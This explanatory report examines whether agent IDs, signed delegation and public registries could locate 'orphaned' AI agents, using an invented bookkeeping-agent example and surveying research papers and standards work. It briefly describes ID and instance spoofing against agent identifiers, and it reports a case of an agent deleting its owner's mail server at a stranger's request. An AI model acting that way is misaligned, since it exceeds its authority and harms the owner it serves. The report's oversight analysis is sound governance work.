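# Agent IDs linked to accountable people as a way to find orphaned AI agents

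## What an orphaned agent is and what an agent ID records

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services, such as sending an email or paying a bill, with little step-by-step direction from a human. Normally a person or organization starts the agent and is responsible for it. An orphaned agent is one that is still running after that person or organization has ceased to exist or can no longer be reached. Since 2024, researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed giving agents IDs that can be traced to a responsible party. Most of them wanted the IDs to help strangers decide whether to trust an agent, to investigate incidents or to control access to services, and whether the same IDs would also help find orphaned agents is a separate question.

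### A bookkeeping agent that outlasts its firm

Suppose two partners run a small company that maintains clients' websites. They set up an agent to do the bookkeeping. It runs on a server that they rent from a hosting company, and it calls a language model that an AI company serves over the internet. On the first of each month it emails invoices to the regular clients. It also chases late payers and answers questions about the bills. The partners pay for the server and the model three years ahead. The following spring they fall out and dissolve the company, and each assumes that the other has shut down the agent. On the first of the next month the agent sends the invoices as usual, even though nobody is maintaining the websites any more.

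The firm is invented, but the example is realistic. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, discusses nearly the same situation. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, says that a customer can buy ten years of computing in advance, just as one can reserve a domain name for ten years, and that whoever started the program "might be long gone" without affecting what it does. An ordinary subscription provides a regular check, because the customer has to keep paying and the payments can be traced to somebody. Prepayment removes that check, and the original payment record may become too old to lead to anyone.

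### Instance, principal, deployer, ID, registry

An orphaned agent is an instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a single chat session as the simplest example of an instance. The underlying model is not orphaned when one customer dies, because many other people use it.

The principal is the person or organization that a record names as responsible for an agent. The term comes from the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement, a standard American summary of the common law, under which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to that other's control. The legal relationship requires two persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so the term applies here only by analogy. It is still useful because it draws attention to control, which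 nobody has over the bookkeeping agent that still acts in the firm's name.

A deployer is an organization that runs an AI system for users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An agent can lose its deployer or its principal without losing the other. If the partners had rented a finished bookkeeping agent from a software company, that company would be the deployer. It would still be in business after the firm closed, and it could stop the agent at any time. But the partners ran the agent themselves. The AI company deploys only the model that the agent calls, and may not know what the calls are for. Chan and colleagues work out their scheme for deployers and leave the details for agents that users run themselves, like this one, to future work.

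An agent ID is a unique identifier for an agent together with the information attached to it. Chan and colleagues call that information "attributes", which can include nearly anything useful, such as past incidents, safety test results, the deployer's name, and other agents that this one has created. They tentatively suggest starting with a system card (a document describing the system and its tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. That set doesn't include a responsible person. They think a user identifier may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system interfaces with critical infrastructure. So an agent could have a valid ID that doesn't let a stranger find its principal unless the deployer is willing to look up the account behind it.

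A registry is a maintained set of records that people or programs can query by agent ID. Maintaining the records is the hard part, because a record entered in 2026 gives the principal as of 2026 and becomes outdated if the principal changes.

### Which agents count as orphans

There are two things to ask about any agent, whether it is running and whether anyone can reach its principal.

| | Principal reachable | Principal unreachable |
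|---|---|---|
| Agent running | Ordinary agent: there is someone to answer for it | **Orphaned agent** |
| Agent stopped | Retired agent | Leftovers: files, accounts and passwords, but nothing acts |

An agent counts as orphaned here only if it is still running and its principal can't be reached. Accounts left over from an agent that has stopped can be a security nuisance, since their passwords may still work, but they don't take actions such as sending invoices.

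Stopped agents sometimes start again. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of speculative design about agents on blockchains, describes an agent that freezes when its wallet is empty and revives when anyone adds money, even decades later. The bookkeeping agent will probably stop for good when the three years are up and the hosting company switches off the server. Doing nothing is therefore a remedy of sorts, but it is slow, and the clients bear the harm in the meantime.

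An agent becomes orphaned when it loses its principal, a change that happens entirely outside the agent. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing on a blockchain marks the moment this happens. Nor does anything on a rented server's invoices, which look the same before and after the principal's dissolution. Monitoring an agent's behaviour will therefore not reliably reveal whether it is orphaned. Somebody has to check on the principal, and an agent ID helps with this only so far as it identifies one.

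### How a principal drops out of reach

The most obvious way for an agent to be orphaned is for the person responsible for it to die. An executor normally takes over a dead person's affairs, but can only switch off an agent they know about and can access. One of the invented speakers in Hu and Fangting is an heir who has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but has nowhere to serve them.

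Dissolution is different because there may be no executor. The bookkeeping firm no longer exists as a legal person, but both partners are alive and a determined client could probably find them. The agent is still an orphan because its principal was the company, though the partners might know the password. Insolvency usually doesn't orphan an agent right away. The company continues to exist for a while under a liquidator, and the agent becomes an orphan only if the liquidator winds up the company without learning of the agent.

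If an agent's record names an employee who has since left, a searcher finds someone who no longer works there. The employer that owns the agent can still be reached and can appoint a successor, so this is the least serious kind of orphan, though large organizations worry about it. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) were "terrified" of agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them.

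Lost access fits the definition least well, because the owner can still answer the phone, explain what the agent is and ask the host for help. Hu and Fangting put it alongside death because an owner who loses the secret phrase to a blockchain wallet also loses the agent. It seems better to call an agent orphaned only when the owner has also lost the contact address in its record, such as a mailbox on a domain that has lapsed.

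An agent can also be orphaned by desertion, when its principal could be found but doesn't want to be. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people may disown their AIs to avoid paying tax on them while still using their services. In Zittrain's nastier example, someone puts $500 into a bot that harasses an enemy online, then forgets the grudge. A scheme that relies on honest self-registration will be least effective against deserters, who have a reason to leave no record or a false one.

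### Unlisted agents and disobedient agents

An unlisted agent is a running agent with no record in the registry that someone is searching. Many unlisted agents have attentive owners. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, as they understand it, agents are now in use inside most organizations without approval, and often without the directors' knowledge. Such an agent may be missing from every company record even though the employee who started it watches it all day.

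The literature does not always distinguish missing records from missing owners. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that keeps gathering articles, mailing subscribers and executing payments after the record of its ownership is lost. The owners' identity is now unknown, but they may well still exist and be collecting the profits, which bothers Fagan, whose main concern at that point is tax. The bookkeeping agent has the opposite problem, because its firm is named on every invoice but no longer exists.

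*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes owners who do not exist from owners whom nobody can identify, but offers the same remedy for both. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, and the paper suggests that a court might likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. Whether the owner is dead or unknown hardly matters to a court that wants something to seize, but it matters a lot to someone searching a registry, because an orphaned agent can have a complete and well-formed record, while an unlisted agent never appears in the search.

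Disobedience is a separate problem from being orphaned. In a case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent that had an owner deleted that owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. The bookkeeping agent, by contrast, does exactly what the partners told it to do. Hu and Fangting expect orphans to go astray eventually, since nobody is left to notice or correct drift. That is plausible for the agents they have in mind, which support themselves by trading and create successors under market pressure, but less clear for an agent with one routine monthly job.

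### What a stranger can learn

A client who receives one of the posthumous invoices is a counterparty, meaning a person, service or other agent that an agent deals with. The invoice gives the firm's name, address and bank account, and the email's technical headers will probably point to a mail service or a server. If she thinks to check the company register, she will find that the firm no longer exists.

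She cannot tell from this whether a person or a program wrote the email, who set the program up, or who can turn it off. Writing back won't settle the question and could mislead her, because the agent's job includes answering questions about bills and it will reply promptly and politely. She could complain to the hosting company, if she can work out which one it is, but the account is paid up and she is not the host's customer.

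Chan and colleagues note that an online service can revoke an orphaned agent's API token (the key a program uses to log in) and perhaps block its network address. The agent can still use other services, where the token does not identify it.

Open-source software projects have already encountered contributors with no evident human behind them. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six projects and finds that only two, LLVM and matplotlib, explicitly cover contributions from autonomous agents. The other four make "the contributor" responsible and do not address cases where no human contributor exists. When an agent submitted code to matplotlib, the maintainers could reject it under an existing rule. SymPy, a mathematics library, had no such rule, and closed a February 2026 proposal for one without adopting it.

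If the email had carried an agent ID naming the firm as principal, the client would have known that she was dealing with an agent and who was listed as responsible for it. But if the contact address in the record were the firm's billing mailbox, the agent would answer that as well. The main benefit to her would be a name she could check against a source other than the agent, and the letterhead had already given her that. An ID would be more useful to a web service, which receives only a stream of automated requests.

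### The proposals since 2024

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) suggested identifiers that a regulator could match to an "agent card" before asking the deployer to investigate an agent or shut it down. In June 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* proposed a separate ID for each instance of a system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) added "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person whose name need not be public. By 2026 much of the activity had moved to technical standards. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* lists the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, and work at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

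The June 2024 paper already raises part of the orphan problem when its abstract notes that it may not be clear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In its example scenario, an agent starts spamming forums without its user's knowledge, the services report its ID to the deployer, and the deployer investigates and perhaps shuts it down. Chan and colleagues recommend IDs as a backup for when users are careless or rarely check their agents, and they concede that a deployer might not respond either. Hu and Fangting object that every available governance tool presumes a principal who "persists, watches, and can be found". That is a little unfair to the June 2024 paper, which plans for inattentive users, although it's still possible to contact an inattentive user.

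According to Blycha and colleagues, the newer standards do not close the gap. They write that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own registry-based architecture, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing ones. The bookkeeping agent supports their point, though. Its logins all still work, but they do not establish who is responsible for it.

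## How an ID ties a running agent to a responsible person

To trace an automated request to a principal, a searcher has to identify the agent that sent it and then who answers for that agent. Designs published since 2024 can show with near certainty which agent sent a request and that somebody once authorized it. They are much less useful for checking whether that person is still around, mostly because nobody designed them for that.

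### The identifier and its attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., June 2024) proposes a two-part identifier, written system:instance. All copies of a system share the first part, and the second belongs to a single instance. The deployer can generate a new instance part whenever a user presses a "new chat" button. A user who reloads a saved session keeps the old ID, because the session's history may still explain how the instance behaves. If the user asks for a different answer and then continues from both versions, each becomes an instance with its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. Fine-tuning the system or replacing its underlying model changes the first part.

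These rules suit chat sessions better than the bookkeeping agent. Over three years the AI company will probably replace the model that the agent calls, so the system part of the ID would change while the agent kept chasing the same late payers. Someone would have to link the new ID to the old one to preserve the history. It is also unclear who would issue the ID. Chan and colleagues describe a user who runs a system, C, on top of two instances, A and B, that deployers run. The deployers can give IDs to A and B but cannot detect C, which corresponds to the bookkeeping agent. Suppose the partners got it an ID anyway, perhaps from whoever wrote the agent software.

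An ID can contain or link to attributes, one of which would be the principal's name. Different readers may see different attributes. A web service gets the ID during the interaction, and a regulator may get it later from the service's records. Chan and colleagues suggest that if an ID includes the results of an identity check on the user, perhaps only government authorities should see them. A regulator could then find the principal's name by looking up an ID, while an invoiced client looking up the same ID could not.

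*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, January 2024) gives a longer list of attributes, which it calls an "agent card". The card describes the underlying system and the specific instance, including the instance's goals, its tools and whether a user or another agent started it. It can also name the people and companies involved, such as the user, the developers and the compute provider (the company whose hardware the agent runs on). For an orphaned agent, the compute provider's name could matter more than the principal's. The bookkeeping firm no longer exists, but a client with the card could contact the hosting company, which does still exist and can switch off the server.

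The June 2024 paper discusses how long an ID should remain available after its agent has stopped. It doesn't discuss the reverse case, in which the principal stops and the agent carries on.

### Four conditions and three attacks

When an ID arrives with a request, the recipient needs a reason to believe it. Chan and colleagues give four conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The ID that arrived is the one its author created.
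2. The claimed author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The recipient trusts the author.

An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID on its way to the recipient (tampering). TLS, the encryption that web browsers already use for secure sites, defends against this by making any alteration detectable.

ID spoofing breaks the second condition, because the attacker writes a new ID and claims that a respectable author issued it. To prevent this, the author signs the ID digitally with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A trusted third party may also have to confirm that the public key belongs to the author, since otherwise the attacker could publish a key under the author's name.

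Instance spoofing, which breaks the third condition, is subtler because the ID is genuine. A fraudster could copy the ID from one of the firm's invoices and attach it to his own invoices, which list a different bank account. The author's signature would still check out because the copy is exact. The defence is to bind the ID to each thing the agent produces, so that the copied ID would not match the fraudster's invoice. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to content, as one way to do this.

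If such defences fail, investigators may accuse the wrong person. Chan and colleagues worry about innocent users who lack the resources to point out flaws in the ID system. An orphaned agent's ID would be attractive to steal because the party with the most reason to complain is gone.

Chan and colleagues leave the fourth condition to others. Their January 2025 paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, gives the cautionary example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The paper cites evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

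The June 2024 paper also sets aside the accuracy of the attributes. Chan and colleagues note that an author who meets all four conditions could still have made a mistake, and that attributes can become outdated. As of April 2024, they report, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original release. They suggest regular audits as a remedy.

The paper reasonably left this out, given how much else it had to cover, but the orphan problem falls entirely within that gap. When the two partners dissolve their company, nobody attacks anything. The next day, the ID is still unaltered, its author is still genuine and trustworthy, and it still belongs to the agent that presents it. A client could run every check in the paper and the ID would pass them all, even though it names a principal that no longer exists.

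### What an ID adds to a login

The bookkeeping agent already has logins, including a key for the language model and another for the mail service. Somebody could in principle trace it through those, but each login identifies it to a single service, so neither provider can tell that the same agent is behind both accounts. Chan and colleagues add in the January 2025 paper that an access token cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it and is no use when two agents deal with each other directly. Network addresses are not much better, because they can change and several users may share one. An ID stays with the agent wherever it operates, so if a client and a mail service both complained about the agent, whoever received the complaints could see that they concerned the same one.

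Ordinary logins also make orphaned agents harder to find, because an agent can make its missing principal look active. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets one application use a person's account with another without learning the password. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that OAuth rests on assumptions that agents violate, partly because agents often act long after any human interaction. Developers who use OAuth without modification end up letting the agent replay the user's own token, or giving it a permanent key with very broad permissions. When the agent replays the user's token, the service attributes its actions to the user. If the mail service closes accounts that nobody has used for six months, it will leave the bookkeeping firm's account open, because the orphaned agent logs in as the firm on the first of every month.

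*AI Identity* describes an on-behalf-of token as the remedy. The agent presents its own credential (a signed piece of data that proves its ID or its authority) together with the user's token, and an authorization server exchanges them for a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. The mail service could then identify the activity as the agent's, and would have no reason to count it as evidence that the partners were still active.

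### Parent and child agents

Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts a second agent to handle late payers, and a client who receives a stern reminder from it needs to trace it to the firm. In the June 2024 design, the second agent's ID links to the bookkeeping agent's ID, so the client could follow that link and find the principal, if the bookkeeping agent's ID records one.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with scam phone calls. A user starts an agent, which creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and has each of them call victims through a telephone service. The service stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links up to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the network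 addresses instead, so in this case IDs might only save time.

The links are also easy to lose. In January 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An agent might call a copy of itself over the internet or program a new agent from scratch, and a deployer who does not know about the sub-agent cannot record which agent created it. A user can also break the link by copying the contents of an old session into a new one. Chan and colleagues say that a deployer could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but that this is invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

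An agent's link to its parent can also break with age. If a deployer deletes the IDs of stopped agents after one year, a child agent that runs for two years will end up linked to a parent ID that no longer exists. The child isn't necessarily orphaned, since its parent was only another agent and the principal may still be alive, but a searcher could no longer reach the principal through that link. Orphans will have this problem more often than other agents because nobody is there to retire them.

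A stricter approach is to make every link in the chain a signed grant of authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed technical standard, requires systems to validate the entire chain of delegation, so a child agent with a gap in its chain would be denied access. It also forbids an agent to pass on more permissions than it has. These rules make the trail back to the first delegator much more reliable. However, the proposal only recommends time limits, and leaves limits on the length of the chain optional. A chain could therefore comply with every mandatory rule and remain valid for years after the person at the top had died. If the bookkeeping firm is at the top, the client can trace the reminder back to the firm, but the firm no longer exists.

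### Signed delegation, step by step

The fullest early account of how a person would sign over authority to an agent comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They build on OAuth 2.0 and on OpenID Connect, an extension that handles logging in. The organization that checks the login is the OpenID Provider, a role that Google and Facebook play for many websites. For the bookkeeping agent it would go like this:

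1. One of the partners logs in to the provider. The provider issues and signs an ID token with information about her, just as it does when she uses the same login for a shopping site.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. If she had got the agent from a vendor, the vendor's software could do this in the background. The agent now has an agent-ID token, which contains its identifier and may also describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other systems.
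3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and says what the agent may do. It should also say when it expires, or where a service can find out whether she has revoked it, meaning withdrawn it permanently.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service. The service checks her signature, checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token, and makes sure that the delegation is still in force and covers the request.

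This improves on an API key because the service learns that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person allowed it to do. However, the partner signed the token, while the principal is the firm. South and colleagues allow for logins that belong to an organization, and if she used one, it would probably disappear along with the firm. A personal login would be more useful to a searcher because it might still lead to her.

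Orphaned agents are hard to find because OAuth was designed to let access continue when the user is absent, which South and colleagues describe as a key requirement. In their example, a calendar service should be able to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without waking her to approve each request. The airline therefore can't tell from these requests whether she is asleep or has died.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, a standard under which the agent carries signed statements that a service can check without always going through one central provider. This improves privacy because the provider no longer sees every service the agent uses. However, developers have to do extra work to support revocation and renewal, which existing OpenID software provides. This is a drawback for handling orphaned agents, because revocation and renewal are the parts of the system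 most likely to stop an agent whose principal has gone.

### A formal account

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, put much the same idea into mathematical form, for agents that trade on blockchains. They separate ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a particular permission for a particular period. With u for the owner, a for the agent, p for the action and t for the time, the agent has authority when all of these hold:

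- (u, a) is in the list of ownerships.
- (u, a, p, start, end) is in the list of delegations.
- start ≤ t ≤ end.
- Nobody has revoked the delegation by time t.

In South and colleagues' scheme, each service must do its own checking. Ramil and colleagues instead put the check in the wallet, a blockchain program through which the agent acts. They prove that the wallet carries out an action if and only if the four conditions hold, provided that fewer than a third of the blockchain's computers are faulty.

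None of the four conditions requires that u still exist. Ramil and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose trading bot has permission to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. On day 15 a monitor detects that the bot is taking 280 milliseconds to respond, above the limit of 245 (its usual 200 plus a tolerance of 45). This suggests that somebody has tampered with the model. Alice gets an alert and revokes the permission. Trades above $10,000 are held for about 13 minutes, so she is in time to stop one already in the queue.

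Suppose Alice died on day 10. She cannot respond to the alert, so the 13 minutes pass without a revocation and the trade goes through. The bot can keep trading until day 30, when the third condition fails and the wallet blocks further trades. The scheme therefore stops an orphaned agent eventually, even if nobody notices that it is orphaned. How long that takes depends on the period the owner chose. Another example delegation in the same paper lasts a calendar year.

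The ownership entry has no end date, so Alice will remain on record as the responsible human. But the record may not reveal who she is, because the system identifies owners by a decentralized identifier, a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key, and Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the owner may be pseudonymous. They also acknowledge that proving who is liable does not ensure payment beyond the collateral the system has locked up in advance.

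### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on a delegation shows that the principal, or someone with the principal's key, once authorized the agent, but not that the principal is still there. The check uses only a message, a signature and a public key, none of which changes when the signer dies, so the result stays the same. Ramil and colleagues count it as an advantage that anyone can verify a signature without contacting the agent or its owner. This helps a busy web service, but it also means the check cannot reveal that the owner is missing.

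A fresh signature from the agent gives a service no new evidence about the principal. The service can make up a random message and ask the agent to sign it on the spot, which proves that the agent is running and has its private key at that moment. The service's most recent evidence about the principal is still the last thing the principal signed.

An expiry date limits how old a valid delegation can be. If a delegation lasts for 30 days and only the principal can renew it, a valid one shows that the principal was active within the last 30 days. The bookkeeping partners would probably have chosen three years, to match the server and the model they had already paid for, and the delegation would then outlast the firm by about as long as the server does. With a one-year delegation, the agent could send up to twelve rounds of invoices after the dissolution, depending on when the partners last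 renewed. With a 30-day delegation, it could send one or possibly two.

This works only if renewal requires a person. Many OAuth systems let software exchange an old token for a new one while the user is away, which is convenient but useless here because no person has to act. The partners might also have left the signing key on the server so that the agent could renew its own delegation, in which case a valid delegation would show only that the key was still there.

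Expiry also has no effect on counterparties who don't check for it. The firm's clients, for example, would still receive the agent's emails after its delegation expired. To stop the emails, the mail service would have to refuse to send them, or the AI company would have to stop responding to the agent's requests. Either one would have to be willing to cut off a paying customer whenever a principal forgot to renew. Even attentive people forget to renew things, such as domain names, so an expired delegation is a reason to look for the principal but doesn't prove that there isn't one.

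### How firmly an ID can be tied to a person

So far, the person at the end of the chain has been whoever logged in. In the January 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues define identity binding as two steps, authenticating an identity and linking it to the agent. Signatures provide the link. Authentication varies widely, and some services can attribute an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous internet user. South and colleagues mention email accounts, "a more robust digital identity" and accounts within an organization as possible ties, but do not compare them. The table ranks ties from weakest to strongest by how well each establishes who the principal is on the day of enrolment. The ranking is a judgment, since a carefully checked company record can establish identity better than a carelessly checked passport.

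| Tie | What it proves at enrolment | What it still proves a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Email account | Somebody could read the mailbox | Almost nothing; mail may still arrive with nobody to read it |
| Payment account | Somebody could pay from the account, and a bank had normally checked the customer's identity | A new payment shows that the account is open and has money in it; an old prepayment shows nothing new |
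| Legal-entity record | A company with that name and number existed | The number still leads to an entry, which may now say that the company has dissolved |
| Government ID | A named person existed and somebody presented their document | Who the person was, but not whether they are alive or how to contact them |
| Biometric check matched to a government ID | The named person was present | The same as the government ID, unless the person repeats the check |

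The order would be different if the aim were to find orphaned agents. A face scan is the strongest proof that the right person was present, but only on the day of the scan. South and colleagues mention Australia's social media ban, under which platforms may ask for a government ID or a face scan to check a user's age, and suggest that platforms could admit agents that act for verified users. Unless the platform repeated the check, an agent would keep its access after its user died. A monthly face scan would be excellent evidence that the responsible person was still there, but few people would put up with one to keep a bookkeeping agent running.

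A biometric check without a document may not provide a name. Chan and colleagues note that identity binding can be set up to reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent. This protects privacy and may be enough for a website that wants to keep out large numbers of fake accounts, but it doesn't tell a searcher whom to contact. They also suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

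The company record is in some ways a weak tie. It is usually public, so a fraudster can copy the company's number, and somebody has to check that the person enrolling the agent is authorised to act for the company. Its advantage is that it can change after the agent's enrolment without any help from the agent or its principal. If the company dissolves, the company register should eventually show it. Email addresses have no comparable register, and a searcher with a passport number would need access to death records to find out whether the holder had died.

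For the bookkeeping agent, the most useful ID would contain the firm's company number, the verified name of one partner and the name of the hosting company. Suppose a client receives an invoice in the autumn after the dissolution and is allowed to see the whole ID. She could confirm from the ID that the invoice came from the firm's agent and that a partner had authorized the agent the year before. She would have to look up the company number to learn that the firm had closed. She could then try the partner, who no longer represents the firm but may remember the password, and if the partner didn't answer, she could write to the hosting company.

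## Public registries of agents proposed or built since 2024

An ID is of little use to the bookkeeping firm's client unless she can look it up in a registry. A registry needs registrars, the organizations that enrol agents and enter their records. By late 2026, China had published national guidance for a registry system, a single author had drafted one for the whole internet, and developers on the Ethereum blockchain had one running. In the United States, the government's standards agency was working on agent identity but had not proposed a public registry.

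Most of these designers wanted agents to recognize each other and do business safely. Someone looking for orphaned agents also needs to know whether a record must name a person or an organization, whether anyone checks the contact details, whether a registrar can revoke or temporarily suspend an entry, and whether participation is mandatory. None of the schemes has a known rule for when a principal stops answering, though they differ in whether a registrar could do anything about it.

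### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a national system. The government's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 only called for exploring a registration platform for agents. On June 26 the national standards administration announced seven technical documents (GB/Z 185-2026) on how agents from different companies should connect. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a report for European companies, gives the official reasons, including weak traceability and the lack of international consensus on managing agents' identities.

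Part 2 of the series covers identity codes, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation of the series, *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), a registration service provider, or registrar, first verifies the agent. It then creates an account, allocates a unique code to the agent and issues credentials. After that, the system supports updating, suspending, reactivating and revoking the agent's identity.

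The ministry does not mention a responsible person or contact details. It promises "uniqueness and traceability from the outset", but the code uniquely identifies the agent. A registrar could easily record and check the identity of whoever applies for the code. The ministry's explanation does not say whether the registrar must do this, or whether "verification" covers the applicant as well as the software.

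For orphaned agents, the four operations are the most promising part of the scheme. A registrar that suspected the bookkeeping firm had closed could suspend the agent's identity, then reactivate it if one of the partners complained. That is much safer than being able only to deactivate it permanently, because a registrar will sometimes be wrong about whether an owner has disappeared. But the ministry describes no periodic renewal and no link to the company register, so the agent's identity would presumably stay active unless somebody reported the firm's dissolution.

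Suspending an agent would also stop only some of its activity. The series requires two agents to authenticate each other before they interact, and it requires identity checks when an agent looks for other agents or calls a tool. A suspended agent should therefore fail whenever it deals with another participant in the system. But, as with an expired delegation, the bookkeeping firm's clients would keep receiving invoices unless the mail service or the AI company refused to serve the agent.

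The seven documents are currently voluntary guidance. SESEC reports that the standards administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot organizations have tested them, but it gives no date. SESEC expects that every agent operating in China may soon need a code to remain compliant. That requirement would probably increase coverage (the share of running agents with a record) more than any voluntary scheme would.

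If Part 2, "Identity code", became law but Part 3, "Identity management", did not, every agent would need a code, but much of the procedure for keeping accounts and credentials up to date might remain optional. If so, a searcher would have many more records but little reason to believe that they were current. However, Part 2 covers the management of codes as well as their format, so it may include some rules for withdrawing them.

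The standards administration also plans to introduce a standard for auditing agents, though SESEC says it is unclear whether it will be mandatory. A regular audit would be a good time to check that an agent's principal still exists. In payments, an August 2026 convention uses the phrase "know your agent", modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account.

### The American project

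The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached agent identity as a problem for organizations that run agents. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked how a company might identify the agents in its own systems, what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task. NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could be used to identify agents.

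This scope leaves out the invoiced client. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover them. To the client, the bookkeeping agent is one of these external agents. Even if the bookkeeping firm had kept an internal directory, it would not help her, because she would have no access to it and the firm would no longer be maintaining it.

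The concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's conference report, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at the conference that more respondents favored adapting existing standards for agents than creating new ones. NIST has since published a summary of the comments. It has also decided to study agents that consumers use as well as those inside companies, which brings its work somewhat closer to the client's situation.

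In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described problems the agency was seeing, including passwords that people shared with their agents and long-lived API keys. *AI Identity* criticizes much the same habits. The NIST post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". Many vendors are already building directories on this pattern for companies' internal use.

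The words "or system" allow an agent to be bound to another piece of software, so a searcher could trace the agent to that software without finding a person. The post also acknowledges that a central list is hard to keep when agents run on people's own computers, and that a company has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent that visits its website. A public registry would be most useful for these agents, which an employer's directory is least likely to include.

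NIST set out ten principles on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent's actions should leave a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

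One advantage of tracing an agent to its launcher is that the answer never goes out of date. If the record named the partner who started the bookkeeping agent, the client could look for her after the firm had closed, and might well find her. But the launcher may not be the principal, the person who answers for the agent today. In a large company, the launcher may have changed jobs twice since starting the agent. A sub-agent's launcher is another program, so the searcher has to trace that program's launcher too.

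The requirement that access be temporary would eventually stop an orphaned agent if only a person can renew that access. Combining the tenets on human involvement and logging might be more useful for finding orphans. If a log recorded each human approval, an investigator could see when a person last took part. In its August post, NIST worries about "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Clicking without reading is poor supervision, but it does show that somebody is there. The bookkeeping agent, however, might never have a reason to ask for approval, because it does low-stakes work on a fixed schedule.

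All this is advice for organizations that choose to follow it, with the strictness depending on how risky an agent's work is. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the cybersecurity centre's page for the project, still lists it as soliciting comments. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

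### A registry that does not require a human

The closest thing to a complete design for a public registry is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Heather Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that how to identify agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in late 2026. She asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what doing so would mean for the people they act for. Two drafts from 2026 suggest opposite answers to her first question. One is meant to give an agent a lasting identity of its own, and the other to connect it to a human.

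The first is Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026). Version 05 is dated October 27, the same day as NIST's tenets. The draft lists 1id.com, where Drake works, among its implementations. It is still far from being a standard, since it is an individual submission that no IETF group has endorsed, and it expires in April 2027 unless Drake replaces it.

The structure resembles the one that manages domain names. A governance authority sets the rules, a single registry operator maintains the master database, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue the short-lived tokens that agents use to log in to services. A counterparty can look up an agent's identifier and decide whether to deal with the agent.

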